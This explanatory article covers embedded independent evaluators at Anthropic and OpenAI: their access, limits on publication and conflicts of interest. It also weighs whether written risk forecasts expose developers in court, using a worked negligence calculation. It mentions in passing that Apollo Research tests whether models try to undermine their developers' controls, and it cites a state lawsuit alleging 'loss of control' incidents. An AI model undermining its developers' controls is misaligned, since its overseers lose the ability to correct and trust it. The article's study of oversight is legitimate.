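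In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of its four assessors, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

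| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Whom it can talk to | Employees in general | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Approved staff |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information but has no veto | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No public results about internal-only models |

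METR's terms would protect forecasts best. Its researchers could compare staff estimates with the summary in a Risk Report and publish their findings. If Anthropic removed too much, METR could say so publicly without revealing the missing details. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team keeps its work separate even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

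Apollo Research would find this harder at OpenAI. If an employee told Apollo's researchers that colleagues had put the risk at 20 per cent, they could publish the figure only if OpenAI confirmed it or they established it independently. They could still report that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited their conclusions.

Critics think OpenAI has gone back on Altman's promise. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by HeadTopics, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI more harshly, but its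 parent organisation is suing the company.

Assessors can also have financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to act as another embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits can have conflicts too. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's employees may become major donors to the kind of organisation that would review the company.

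Embedded evaluators can reveal that executives ignored a forecast, but they can't make executives follow it. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment in early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. If the assessment goes ahead, it could provide the first independent account of what happens between a safety result and a launch at OpenAI. The researchers could also ask whether anyone made a forecast and whether it changed the decision.

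### Could a written forecast be used in court?

A company's lawyers may object to internal forecasting. If a model causes a disaster, a victim's lawyers could show a jury that staff had put the chance at 2 per cent and the company had gone ahead. Staff who expect this may write down a lower number or none at all.

The objection is stronger because American courts sometimes use similar arithmetic. Under a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company can be negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example, a $50 million safeguard would prevent half the expected harm from a $10 billion incident. If staff put the chance of the incident at 2 per cent, the safeguard is worth:

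0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $100 million

A company that recorded this forecast and then rejected the safeguard would have written much of the case against itself.

But the same record would help a company that had acted sensibly. If staff had put the chance at 0.4 per cent, the safeguard would have been worth only $20 million, and the company could show that it had considered the risk carefully. A company that avoided forecasts could still be liable, because a court can also ask what a careful company should have known.

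A developer leaves plenty of evidence besides its forecasts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general pointed to 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", along with a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He didn't need a staff forecast to make that accusation. No public case seems to have depended on an AI developer's written risk forecast, and nobody has measured whether fear of lawsuits makes a developer's staff less candid.

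Lawyers might try to keep forecasts out of court by commissioning them as part of confidential legal advice. This might not work, and if it did, it would also hide the forecasts from the evaluators at METR, because Anthropic withholds legally privileged material from them. Giving estimates to the board only in conversation would also leave less evidence, but then nobody could score them or show later that an executive had ignored them.

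A better approach is to record the company's response beside each forecast. An entry might show that staff put the chance of an incident at 2 per cent, that the company then added a filter, and that staff put the remaining chance at 0.3 per cent in a second poll. Lawyers can help decide the format and how long to keep the records, provided they do so before anyone knows the forecasts.
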